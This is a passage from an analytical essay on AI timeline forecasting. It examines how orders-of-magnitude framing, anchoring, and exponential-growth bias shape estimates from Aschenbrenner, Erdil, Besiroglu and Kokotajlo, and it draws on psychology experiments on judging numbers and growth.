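### Whether anyone can measure the combined unit

Critics of the essay object that its OOMs do not measure anything definite. Aschenbrenner uses the term for computation, for improvements in algorithms and sometimes, it seems, for ability. A chart of "OOMs" can suggest that all three rise together, even though the relationship between computation and general intelligence is the point in dispute.

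Defenders reply that people can count floating-point operations, and that the essay explains how it converts the rest. Gains from algorithms become effective compute in the usual way, and researchers can estimate the gain from unhobbling by asking how much extra computation would have improved the model by the same amount. Critics answer that Aschenbrenner mostly uses the total, which isn't measurable just because one part of it is.

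The reply holds for raw computation and partly holds for algorithms, where the answer depends on the performance measure and the size of the run. It is much weaker for the last step, from OOMs to ability. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a podcast from March 2025, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimates that computers needed about five OOMs more computation and software progress to go from decent club player to world champion at chess. In Aschenbrenner's account, five OOMs take an AI from preschool to high school. Both estimates could be right, in which case we can't tell how much better AI will become at a particular job just from knowing that it will gain five OOMs.

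Erdil also rejects the school comparison itself. He says models do not develop in stages as children do. They solve puzzles they used to get wrong, but then fail on others that a person would find no harder.

### What has happened to the trends since 2024

The raw computation used to train AI models has roughly kept pace with the trend in the essay. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, it has grown by 0.7 OOMs a year since 2020, faster than Aschenbrenner's 0.5. The largest training run in Epoch's records, for Grok 4, used between 12 and 63 times as much computation as GPT-4, or 1.1 to 1.8 OOMs more, based on the range Aschenbrenner gives for GPT-4. Grok 4 came out about 2.3 years after GPT-4, and his trend implies an increase of about 1.2 OOMs over that time.

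But Grok 4 was still the largest known run in November 2026, when the trend would have reached 1.8 OOMs. Reaching the 2 OOMs that he considered very likely by the end of 2027 would take a run 1.6 to 8 times as large as Grok 4's. A company may already have trained such a model without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate its size.

The commonly used estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year equals 0.48 OOMs a year, almost exactly what Aschenbrenner assumed. But the estimate has all the definitional problems of effective compute, so it is weaker support than the figures for raw computation.

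*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades the whole essay series, including its claims about politics and security. By mid-2026 it counted three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. These grades cover only eight predictions and come from one writer, in a post written partly by AI. Even if a prediction about the growth of computation comes true, that doesn't confirm that the growth leads to AGI by 2027.

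### Erdil's nine orders of magnitude

Erdil uses the same kind of count to argue for a late date. Matthew Barnett had suggested in the podcast that AI progresses by gaining a limited number of abilities one after another: games such as Go in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four abilities remained, the same pace would put AGI 10 to 15 years away. If only two or three remained, Barnett asked, how could Erdil be confident that AI would not gain them during "our current massive scale up of compute"?

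Erdil answered that the growth was "not actually that massive". So far, the two men had given opposite verdicts on the same growth, and a listener had no way to choose between them. Then Barnett asked how much computation had grown over the ten years in which AI gained those three abilities. "Nine orders of magnitude," said Erdil. Barnett agreed that another nine would be a great deal and called it a very good point.

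The number mattered because readers could compare "massive" with it. Erdil expected the largest training runs to reach about 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of the decade. That is 2,000 times the training compute of Grok 4, or 3.3 OOMs, which sounds enormous by itself but is a little over a third of nine OOMs.

Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu spelled out the argument a month later in *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel. He counted nine or ten OOMs since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and about one major new ability for every three OOMs. He thought there might be "three or four orders of magnitude of scaling left" before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the same rate, that would produce one more major ability. But an AI that could do all remote work might still need several, such as staying coherent over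 long periods, acting independently, and handling images and sound as people do.

Suppose, for illustration, that raw computation keeps growing by 0.7 OOMs a year for another 4 OOMs, then slows to Aschenbrenner's figure for Moore's law, 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. If each new ability takes 3 OOMs, the wait depends almost entirely on how many are missing:

| Abilities still missing | OOMs needed | Years |
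|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 19–26 |
| 3 | 9 | 39–56 |

In reality, growth would probably slow gradually, and better algorithms could shorten all of these waits. But the large jump between the first two rows would remain, because the second ability needs more OOMs than the fast period provides.

The exchange rate is the weak part of the argument. It is based on three breakthroughs, and someone who divided AI progress into five or ten abilities would get a different rate. Computation grew by three OOMs between breakthroughs, but that doesn't prove that each breakthrough required that much growth. The decade is also approximate. If the nine or ten OOMs began with AlexNet, they took about 12 and a half years, which gives a rate of 0.7 to 0.8 OOMs a year instead of 0.9 or 1.

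Erdil's doubts about AI's ability to act independently came partly from the models of early 2025, one of which had spent days stuck in a cave in a Pokémon game. He had said a clear and rapid trend on that kind of task would change his mind more than the growth in AI companies' revenue had. AI agents have improved enormously since early 2025.

Erdil and Aschenbrenner disagree less about growth than their conclusions suggest. Aschenbrenner writes in an addendum to his essay that this decade's growth depends on gains that companies can make only once. Spending on a training cluster can rise from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, but it cannot keep multiplying once it is a noticeable fraction of the economy. Chips can become specialised for AI only once. He expects a "slow slog" after the early 2030s and says AGI might be a long way off if current growth does not produce it. Erdil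 gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade, which is high for someone whose median was 30 years away.

Aschenbrenner and Erdil both expect many OOMs soon and few afterwards. They disagree about how many OOMs AGI requires and how much algorithmic progress to count. Aschenbrenner includes algorithms at 0.5 OOMs a year. Erdil doubts that software adds another fourfold gain every year on top of hardware, and in Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* he puts more weight on shortages of real-world data and of computation for experiments. Counting algorithmic gains would strengthen the case for the early date if algorithms kept improving quickly after spending slowed. Counting past gains would not be enough by itself, because it would also raise the number of OOMs that each earlier breakthrough took.

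### The same gaps restated

The table puts these writers' figures into common terms, using the growth rate each states or implies. The second and third rows start from Grok 4, which came out a few months after the podcast, and use the fourfold yearly growth in raw computation implied by Erdil's remark about software.

| Speaker and date | What the figure describes | Ratio | OOMs | OOMs a year | Years |
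|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Effective compute gained from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | 100,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Barnett, March 2025 | The "massive" growth in raw computation by about 2030 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Erdil, March 2025 | The same growth, "not actually that massive" | 2,000 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Erdil, March 2025 | Raw computation gained during the last three breakthroughs | 1 billion | 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
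| Besiroglu, April 2025 | Raw computation "left" before costs become extreme | 1,000–10,000 | 3–4 | 1 | 3–4 |

Besiroglu expects AGI later than Aschenbrenner or Barnett do, yet he has the smallest number of years in the table. His three or four OOMs measure the distance to the end of rapid growth, while Aschenbrenner's five measure the distance to AGI. A small number therefore supports an early date in Aschenbrenner's case but counts against one in Besiroglu's. Readers who remember only "three or four OOMs" could easily mistake it for evidence that AGI will arrive early.

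Another speaker from Epoch AI, its director Jaime Sevilla, used a ratio. He said in the organisation's *Epoch After Hours* that he and his colleagues expected "this 10,000 times increase" in computation by the end of the decade. That equals the top of Besiroglu's range, though Sevilla may have counted from an earlier model. "10,000 times" makes the amount sound large, while "four orders of magnitude left" makes it sound nearly used up. The unit effect may contribute to this difference, but the words "increase" and "left" would probably be enough to produce it.

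### When the words carry information

"Left" is a fair word for Besiroglu to use, because he gives a reason to expect growth to slow, which is the share of world output that further growth would consume. A reader who learns this should stop estimating the time left by dividing the remaining gap by 0.7. Aschenbrenner's "racing" and "slow slog" are more colourful, but he also supplies figures, so a reader can work out his view of the rate without those words. He expects more than 10 OOMs this decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 in a decade of Moore's law. Five OOMs would take 33 to 50 years at the slower pace.

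Elsewhere he gives no such help. Models in 2024 could usefully "think" for a few hundred tokens, or pieces of words, before answering. Aschenbrenner wanted them to use millions, an increase of four OOMs, and wrote that this might "merely" take some small improvements in algorithms. He gave no rate of progress and no past case from which to estimate one, so a reader in June 2024 had only the word "merely" to judge how quickly the gap might close. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, a few months later, and his optimism turned out to be largely justified. Readers likewise had no way to judge "massive" or "not actually that massive" until Erdil mentioned the nine OOMs.

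"Still" in the title of Patel's interview is odder, because it suggests that AGI has failed to get any closer. The title also gives a figure of 30 years. In the interview, Erdil's date for an AI that can do everything a remote worker does is around 2045, which was 20 years away, and Besiroglu's is somewhat earlier. Erdil's estimates had been getting shorter. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, his median for automating 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Ajeya Cotra and 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo. By March 2025 he gave about 30 years for AI that could do any job that can be done remotely. The questions were not identical, but a reader who saw only the title would have missed both the 2045 date and the fact that his estimates were getting shorter.

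## How starting numbers pull estimates of required computing power

Someone who remembers the "30 years" in Patel's title has a number in mind the next time they estimate when AGI will arrive. Anchoring on such a number could greatly affect estimates of the computing power AGI needs, because nobody knows the true figure and published guesses differ by many orders of magnitude.

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, people first judged whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then gave their own estimate. The wheel's two numbers were 55 points apart, and the median estimates were 20 points apart, or 36 percent of that distance.

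People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in reverse. Participants didn't have time to finish multiplying, so they worked out the first few steps and guessed the rest. The median guess was 512 when the small numbers came first and 2,250 when the large ones did. The answer is 40,320, so the guesses were too low by 1.9 and 1.3 OOMs. A forecaster who starts from today's largest training run and works upward could underestimate the required computing power in the same way.

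### Why anchors might work

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move toward values that seem more plausible, and stop too soon. Suppose someone thinks AGI could take anything from 10²⁸ to 10³⁶ FLOP. They would stop near 10²⁸ if they started from a much smaller number and near 10³⁶ if they started from a much larger one. With the same beliefs, the person could give estimates eight OOMs apart, which is more than 11 years of growth at 0.7 OOMs a year.

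If people adjust like this, their estimates should move away from the anchor in one direction. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) looked for that movement in a preregistered study, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, and found no evidence of it.

Another explanation is selective recall. When people consider whether the answer might be close to the anchor, they think of reasons it could be, and those reasons are still on their mind when they make their own estimate. A forecaster asked whether AGI needs more or less than 10³⁵ FLOP might think of how long evolution took to produce human intelligence. If the figure were 10²⁷ FLOP instead, the same forecaster might think of how much current models can already do.

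The psychologists Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed a third explanation, scale distortion, in which the anchor changes how people use the scale but not what they believe about the thing they are judging. For example, 1,000 pounds sounds very heavy to someone who has just thought about a 20-pound dog. They may therefore give a lower weight for a giraffe, even though their idea of the giraffe's size hasn't changed.

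These explanations imply different effects on AI dates. If anchoring works through selective recall, a high anchor should make AGI seem harder to build, so people should also expect it later. If it works through scale distortion, a high anchor would raise the FLOP estimate but might not change the answer to a direct question about the date. The date would change only if the forecaster calculated it from the FLOP estimate, as many AI forecasters do. Weber and Röseler (2025) call anchoring very robust but write that its mechanisms are still not fully clear.

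### How strong the effect is

Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 measurements of anchoring, 1,280 of which compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If the answers follow a bell curve, a person who saw the high anchor would give a larger estimate than a person who saw the low one about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if anchors had no effect. The effect was still large after a correction for journals' preference for positive results.

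The effect varied a great deal between studies and was weak or absent for numbers that people just happened to see. The figure "12 OOMs" may therefore influence a reader who has to decide whether 12 OOMs would be enough more than one who only comes across it in an article. The effect also seems to be smaller for prices. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

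Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from anchoring. *What have I just done?* cites research in which anchors influenced experienced estate agents and judges, and a study in which people who knew a lot about German cars were no less susceptible when estimating the cars' prices. Other studies have found that knowledge does limit the effect. It is also hard to select forecasters who resist anchors, because existing tests of individual susceptibility are unreliable. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) found this using more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*.

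### Adjusting by ratios or by differences

In most anchoring experiments the plausible answers lie within an OOM or two of each other. When they span ten OOMs, the effect of an anchor depends on whether people adjust the quantity itself or its exponent. Suppose a forecaster gives an anchor one-third of the weight and their own estimate two-thirds:

| Own estimate | Anchor | Result if they average FLOP | Result if they average exponents |
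|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ | 10^34.5 | 10³¹ |
| 10³⁵ | 10²⁹ | 10^34.8 | 10³³ |

If people average an anchor with their own estimate in FLOP, a high anchor almost entirely determines the result, while a low one has almost no effect. High and low anchors have equal influence if people average the exponents instead.

The wheel-of-fortune results fit both methods. The estimates moved by 36 percent of the distance between the anchors when measured in percentage points, and by 31 percent in OOMs. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2021) provides better evidence. It reports 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, in which anchors had larger effects on larger quantities, such as the number of dots in a picture or the price of a hotel room. Lee and Morewedge attribute this to uncertainty that grows in proportion to the size of the quantity. Someone who could be wrong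 by 20 dots in 100 could be wrong by 200 in 1,000. These errors are the same size on a log scale, so the result suggests that people adjust by ratios.

None of those experiments used exponents. A person who sees 10³⁵ will probably adjust the 35, since it is the only part that is easy to change. Going from 35 to 33 looks like a small correction, although it removes 99 percent of the FLOP, so people may stop there even when they have good reason to go much further.

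Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* makes this kind of adjustment explicitly. It calculates an upper bound on the effective compute needed to automate high-quality reasoning, then shifts the distribution downward because the true requirement is probably lower. It multiplies each value's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in OOMs, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP becomes about 10³² and one of 10²⁸ becomes about 10²⁷. Because the factor is stated, anyone who thinks the correction is too small can change it, which they couldn't do if a forecaster had adjusted by feel.

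### Remembered earthquakes

People also anchor on log-scale numbers in the news. Celsi, Wolfinbarger and Wald (2005), in *The effects of earthquake measurement concepts and magnitude anchoring on individuals' perceptions*, studied how laypeople, professionals and experts in California judged earthquake risk. People's memories of how strong an earthquake had felt shifted toward the magnitude they had seen reported.

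Magnitude describes an earthquake at its source, and shaking weakens with distance. Someone far from a magnitude 7 earthquake may feel only a mild tremor but remember it as "a 7" and conclude that a 7 isn't so bad. The participants tended to underestimate how much earthquakes could affect them, which the researchers attribute largely to overestimates of what they had already experienced. Similarly, someone who reads that a new AI model took ten times as much computation as the last one might remember a bigger improvement than they noticed when using it.

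The pull was weaker among people who understood the earthquake magnitude scale and how shaking fades with distance. This suggests that explaining OOMs to readers might help, but it doesn't prove it, because people who already understand a scale may differ from others in many ways.

### Two senses of "anchor"

AI forecasters use the word "anchor" for two kinds of number. A biological anchor, such as the brain's computation in Cotra's 2020 forecast, is evidence that the forecaster chooses openly and justifies. A psychological anchor shifts an estimate without being evidence for the change, as when a number from a wheel of fortune influences people's guesses about the United Nations.

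The same number can be both a biological anchor, which gives a reason for an estimate, and a psychological anchor, which biases it. A forecaster can check for this bias by asking what they would estimate if they no longer believed the reason. Suppose someone estimates that AGI needs 10³⁵ FLOP because of a comparison with the brain, and then decides that the comparison is worthless. Their estimate should return to whatever the rest of their evidence supports. If it stays close to 10³⁵ when that evidence supports a different figure, the original number is still biasing their estimate.

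A starting number can pull later estimates gradually, as people repeat it without its argument or error bars. This can also happen when forecasters describe their own view as a correction to someone else's. Daniel Kokotajlo has written that when people ask about his timelines, he tells them, "It's like Ajeya's, except…" In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, he put the centre of his distribution for the computation required a few orders of magnitude below Ajeya Cotra's, partly because he was much less enthusiastic about the comparison with the brain.

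This is a natural way to explain a disagreement, and Kokotajlo had studied Cotra's report in detail, so it doesn't show that her number biased him. But anyone who starts from another forecaster's figure and subtracts something for each objection could easily subtract too little. A good check is to make a second estimate from different evidence before looking at the figure again.

### Kokotajlo's 12 orders of magnitude

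In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagines that a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes computers a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. OpenAI then uses 10³⁵ FLOP to train a model, instead of the 10²³ it used for GPT-3. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that transformative AI, which he defines as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would appear by the end of 2020. This is a vivid way of asking how likely it is that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough to train such an AI with the ideas of 2020.

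Kokotajlo describes five projects that developers could try. One is OmegaStar, a game-playing AI the size of a human brain that trains on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store. Another is Amp(GPT-7), a huge language model whose copies divide tasks among themselves. The other three are a simulation of evolution, an engineering system that tests millions of designs in simulation, and a search through simulated brains. Kokotajlo thought there was a 90 percent chance that 12 orders of magnitude more computing power would suffice, and wrote that he would have said 99 percent if he hadn't been trying to be humble. He later lowered the figure to about 80 percent after talking to sceptics.

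The number 12 came from Cotra's forecast. Her median for the computation required was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, which Kokotajlo measured from her graph with a ruler, so she in effect gave 12 orders of magnitude a 50 percent chance. To see how an 80 percent chance would change her dates, he multiplied every probability in her distribution below 10³⁵ by 1.6. Her 30 percent chance of advanced AI by a little after 2040 became 48 percent, so her median of about 2050 moved about ten years earlier.

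Readers who might never open Cotra's report were now answering a question that started from a figure she had derived partly from biology. Kokotajlo's own answer could also act as an anchor, because he followed it immediately with a poll on the same question. He expected many answers of 10, 20 or 50 percent and was very surprised when the respondents agreed with him. His arguments may have persuaded them, or the people who chose to answer may have agreed already. But they had also just read "90%" and "99%", so a poll placed before his answer would have been a fairer test.

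### Whether an argument about 12 OOMs applies to 6

Soon afterwards, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret agreed in *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* that the five projects were worrying, but objected that Kokotajlo had not shown that anyone could get 12 more OOMs soon. They wrote that if nobody could, his post might even lead some readers to expect transformative AI later than they otherwise would, because its most convincing examples needed an unattainable amount of computation.

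Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect 12 more OOMs any time soon either. He argued that if 12 OOMs would very probably be enough, then six are more likely to be enough than people would otherwise think. He compared this to estimating how much steel a local bridge will need. Someone who knows little about bridges might consider anything from 100 tons to a billion. If they then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they should rule out the larger amounts and spread the probability they had given those over all the smaller amounts, not just the ones slightly below 450,000.

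Shimi was not convinced. He asked why showing how to make something for a trillion dollars should change anyone's mind about making it for a million. He saw the examples, which assumed 12 OOMs, as a reason to put more probability near 12 but not at six.

In the comments on the review, Kokotajlo answered that this would produce an implausible distribution. If someone gives 12 OOMs an 80 percent chance of being enough and six OOMs only 20 percent, then the range from seven through 12 gets 60 percentage points, or ten per OOM on average. That leaves only 20 points for 13 OOMs or more. Kokotajlo couldn't see why anyone would think 11 was so much more likely than 13 to be the number needed. He thought a person who gave 12 OOMs an 80 percent chance should give nine at least 50 percent and six at least 25 percent.

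Shimi argued that if a trillionfold increase in computing power weren't enough, there would have to be some fundamental obstacle, and one more OOM would be unlikely to overcome it. That is a decent reason to put little probability on 13 OOMs, but it doesn't explain why the range from seven to 12 should get three times as much probability as the range up to six.

Another commenter used two coin tosses to show that spreading the probability proportionally can be a mistake. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The chances are 50, 25 and 25 percent. If we learn that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and scaling up the other chances proportionally would give 67 percent for a score of 1 and 33 percent for a score of 2. The correct chance is 50 percent for each,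 because the second coin has no bearing on the first. Similarly, success within a few OOMs might depend on a surprise, such as a technique that scales unusually well, and examples with a trillion times more computation might not be evidence about whether that surprise will happen.

Kokotajlo pointed out that the second coin also eliminates half of the ways to score 1, so the ordinary rule works once every case is listed. The remaining dispute is over which cases a forecaster should list. Kokotajlo thought that existing methods could turn out to be enough after any number of orders of magnitude, starting from one. The commenter thought that the chance for low numbers should rise, but less than proportionally.

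The commenter's position seems right to me as a matter of probability, and the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that six more OOMs of computing power would be enough and a 50 percent chance that 12 would, then raises the second figure to 80 percent. Spreading the increase proportionally over the range up to 12 OOMs raises the chance for six to 32 percent, while putting the whole increase near 12 leaves it at 20 percent. The correct figure is probably in between.

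Shimi's first reaction looks like anchoring. Kokotajlo had written that most of the probability should lie "by the 10^35 mark", and Shimi admitted he had read "by" as "at". That was probably one reason he had focused on 12 OOMs, a number that was also in the title. But one misreading is weak evidence, and readers can focus on 12 for sensible reasons. Kokotajlo conceded that his choice of number might look suspicious, since an author who could make the case with six OOMs would presumably have done so. He had avoided six partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI that someone might soon be able to build.

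He also suggested ways to depend less on a single number. In a footnote to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he recommended asking about 10²⁹ FLOP when everyone in a conversation thinks 10³⁵ would be plenty, and about 10⁴¹ when everyone thinks it would be too little. He also encouraged people to draw their whole distribution on a grid, with one square for each percentage point. They then have to decide how much probability to put at three, six and nine OOMs, and can see whether it is concentrated around the number in the question.

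AI developers have since covered much of the disputed range. Grok 4 took about 3.2 OOMs more computation than GPT-3, which used closer to 3 × 10²³ FLOP than the rounded 10²³. If better algorithms tripled the value of each FLOP every year, they added another 2.4 OOMs in the five years between the two models, for a total of nearly six. AI had not transformed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution by then. However, such a change would take time to appear, and Kokotajlo's story gave developers five years to use their new computers. A forecaster might have started with a 25 percent chance that six OOMs would be enough and an 80 percent chance that 12 would. Ruling out everything up to six would leave a 55 in 75 chance, or 73 percent, that the next six will be enough.

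### Large inputs and missing outcomes

A reviewer in the comments under Kokotajlo's post liked the question but complained that the descriptions of the five projects listed only their inputs, leaving readers to imagine the results. Amp(GPT-7), for example, includes 50,000 generations of artificial evolution. With the computation used for GPT-3, developers could have run a smaller version with about 1,600 generations. The reviewer asked whether that was too few, and for what purpose. The numbers sounded big, but nobody could judge them without knowing what each amount would achieve.

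The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly suspected that the argument was persuasive partly because a trillion feels impressive. He wondered how persuasive it would have been in earlier periods, when people could have asked the same question about each millionfold increase. He still gave 12 OOMs a 65 percent chance of being enough for the advanced AI systems he was studying.

Kokotajlo replied that a trillion did not feel like a lot to him, or like anything at all, and that he wrote the examples to give the number some meaning. He thought the method would not have misled people in 2010, because they had no record of models improving steadily with size. He guessed that AI experts then would have doubted that Amp(GPT-7) could even write grammatical English. He agreed with the reviewer that he had left out most of the argument that his five projects would transform the world. He would have based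 that argument on trends in model performance. He invited critics to explain why none of the projects would work.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the simulated-brains project using the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. He calculated that simulating 100 generations of 100 worm brains for a day each would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cost around $3. He asked why, if the method had a good chance of producing something as capable as a human, nobody had used it to produce something as capable as a worm. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each one individually. Shah replied that even if they were 100 times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. People could actually try this experiment, unlike the trillionfold increase. Kokotajlo considered the simulated-brains project the least promising of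 the five but still gave it a better than even chance.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since tried to connect OOMs to results in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* In one scenario, six OOMs of progress produce the equivalent of 20 million AI workers, each running at 200 times human speed and far more able than the best human researchers. That outcome depends on an assumption about how much ability each OOM adds. The scenario measures ability by rank among humans, but Redwood tentatively favours standard deviations because rank may understate gains beyond the human range.

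## How people judge growth from rates, doubling times and graphs

Readers also need a growth rate to turn a gap into a date, and people make large mistakes about growth even when they know the rate exactly. They tend to underestimate how big a quantity will get if it keeps multiplying, which psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias. A reader with this bias may expect AI to reach a target later than the figures imply, and the size of the mistake depends heavily on how the growth is presented.

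### The first experiments

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on exponential-growth bias in 1975, according to *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2012). Participants saw exponential growth as a series of numbers or a graph and continued it by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar) gives the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971 and at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. At the same rate it would reach 22,026 in 1980, which many readers find hard to believe.

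Wagenaar and Sagaria described the mistakes with a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b every year, people continue it as if the factor were αe^(βb). Someone with no bias has α = β = 1. Participants typically had an α of 1 or a little more, but their β was only about 0.2 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs.

When α is 1, β is the share of the OOMs that a person takes into account, because b measures growth on a log scale. The index in the example grows by 2.2 OOMs between 1975 and 1980, but someone with a β of 0.2 would expect 0.43 OOMs and predict about 400. Showing people a longer stretch of the series doesn't help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

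People do better when the series shrinks exponentially instead of growing. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students shrinking series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after another five years. Among the students who predicted the value for 1980, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter were about right. Other students estimated when the series would fall to a given level. The correct answer was always 1980, and even the students a quarter of the way up from the bottom answered 1980 or 1982.

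Timmers and Wagenaar think shrinking series are easier to judge because the numbers people see already cover most of the range, and the answer can't go below zero. A writer could also describe an AI gap as a shrinking series. At fivefold yearly growth, a 10,000-fold gap shrinks to 2,000-fold after one year, then to 400, 80, 16 and 3.2 in the following years.

The advantage was smaller with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves that would reach the edge of the graph at the same moment. One curve followed exponential growth, which starts slowly and gets steeper, and the other followed exponential decline, which starts steeply and levels off. The students expected the curve that levels off to get there first 67 percent of the time, and the results hardly changed when the researchers turned the graphs upside down. Someone who simply extended both curves as straight lines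 would also pick the curve that levels off, so this result doesn't show that the students understood exponential decline better.

### A measure outside the laboratory

Levy and Tasoff measured the bias in a representative sample of Americans, who answered financial questions online. They paid people for accuracy and let them use calculators or ask friends for help. In their model, a person treats a share c of the interest as compounding and the rest as simple interest. A quantity Q that grows by a fraction i each year then seems to reach

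**Q × [(1 + ci)ᵗ + (1 − c) × i × t]**

after t years. Someone with c = 1 is right, and someone with c = 0 expects growth in a straight line. About a third of the sample had a c of zero, the typical value was about half, and 96 percent were below 1. Neither age nor education made a difference, and nor did a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate.

A c of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 62 percent more life savings, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the mistake extends beyond quiz questions. Stango and Zinman had earlier linked the bias to higher short-term debt and lower net worth, using American household surveys from 1977 and 1983.

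The two models give very different answers for a 10,000-fold gap that closes at fivefold yearly growth:

| How someone extends the growth | Growth expected over 5.7 years | Expected wait for 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 10,000-fold | 5.7 years |
| Half of the growth compounds (c = 0.5) | 550-fold | 8.4 years |
| None of the growth compounds (c = 0) | 24-fold | 2,500 years |
| A fifth of the OOMs count (β = 0.2) | 6-fold | 29 years |

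These figures are illustrations, since Levy and Tasoff estimated c from questions about money, which rarely grows fivefold in a year. The figures also depend on the assumption that people work out a date by extending their mistaken idea of growth until it reaches the target. Later experiments suggest that people don't do this when someone simply asks them for the date.

### Cases reached or time taken

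In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested 459 non-STEM students at Swiss universities in late March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops because of COVID-19. The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and answered questions without a calculator.

The researchers varied how they described an outbreak's growth and what they asked students to estimate. Some students read that cases grew by 26 percent a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is practically the same rate. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others the number of days until one million cases. Each student also answered the same type of question about a slower outbreak, described in the same way, which grew by 9 percent a day or doubled every eight days. The last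 column counts everyone who underestimated the growth by giving either too few cases or too many days.

| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days to 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
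| Doubling every 3 days | Days to 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |
| 9% a day | Cases after 30 days | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | Cases after 30 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 9% a day | Days to 1 million cases | 80 | 90 | 54% |
| Doubling every 8 days | Days to 1 million cases | 80 | 80 | 28% |

Going from 974 cases to one million is a rise of three OOMs. The median student who read that cases grew "26 percent a day" expected a rise of only 1.2 OOMs, to about 15,000 cases, and the median student who read that cases doubled "every three days" expected 2.4. Someone who ignored compounding and added 26 percent of the original 974 cases each day would get about 8,600 after 30 days, which isn't far below 15,000.

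Asking people how long the growth would take nearly removed the bias. The 42 percent share is about what we would expect if people guessed too high as often as too low. Among students who read "every three days", the median answer was 30 days and only 21 percent answered more than that, so at least 29 percent must have answered exactly 30. Many of them had probably counted ten doublings and multiplied by three.

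Students who knew the same growth rate held incompatible views of the outbreak depending on which question they were asked, which is a framing effect in the strict sense. Someone who expects 15,000 cases after 30 days, and thinks growth will continue at that pace, should expect to wait 76 days for one million, but the median answer to the time question was 30 days. Errors do look smaller in days than in cases, since at 26 percent a day a tenfold error in the number of cases equals an error of ten days, but this doesn't explain the difference between the answers.

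### Why the time question is easier

If 974 cases double every three days, a student has to calculate 974 × 2¹⁰ to find the number of cases after 30 days. The first doubling adds 974 cases and the last adds about half a million, so anyone who assumes that every doubling adds as many cases as the first will greatly underestimate the total.

The habit of thinking in straight lines helps when the question is how long growth will take, because each OOM takes the same time. At this rate, going from 1,000 cases to 10,000 takes about ten days, and so does going from 100,000 to one million. Dividing the gap in OOMs by the OOMs gained per day gives the total time, here 3 ÷ 0.1, or about 30 days. A student who knows that cases double about every three days can instead count the doublings and multiply by three.

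The students still had to work out that about ten doublings separate 974 from one million. A reader who learns that an AI system is four OOMs short of a target, and gains 0.7 OOMs a year, can skip that step and just divide. Describing a gap in OOMs may therefore correct a bias as well as create one. Compared with "10,000-fold short and growing fivefold a year", the OOM version should produce fewer answers that are much too late. If people who see the OOM version expect the target sooner, that alone wouldn't show that the OOMs misled them.

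This is an extrapolation, because Schonger and Sele compared growth rates with doubling times and didn't test orders of magnitude, which may be harder to picture than doublings.

### Judging a slowdown

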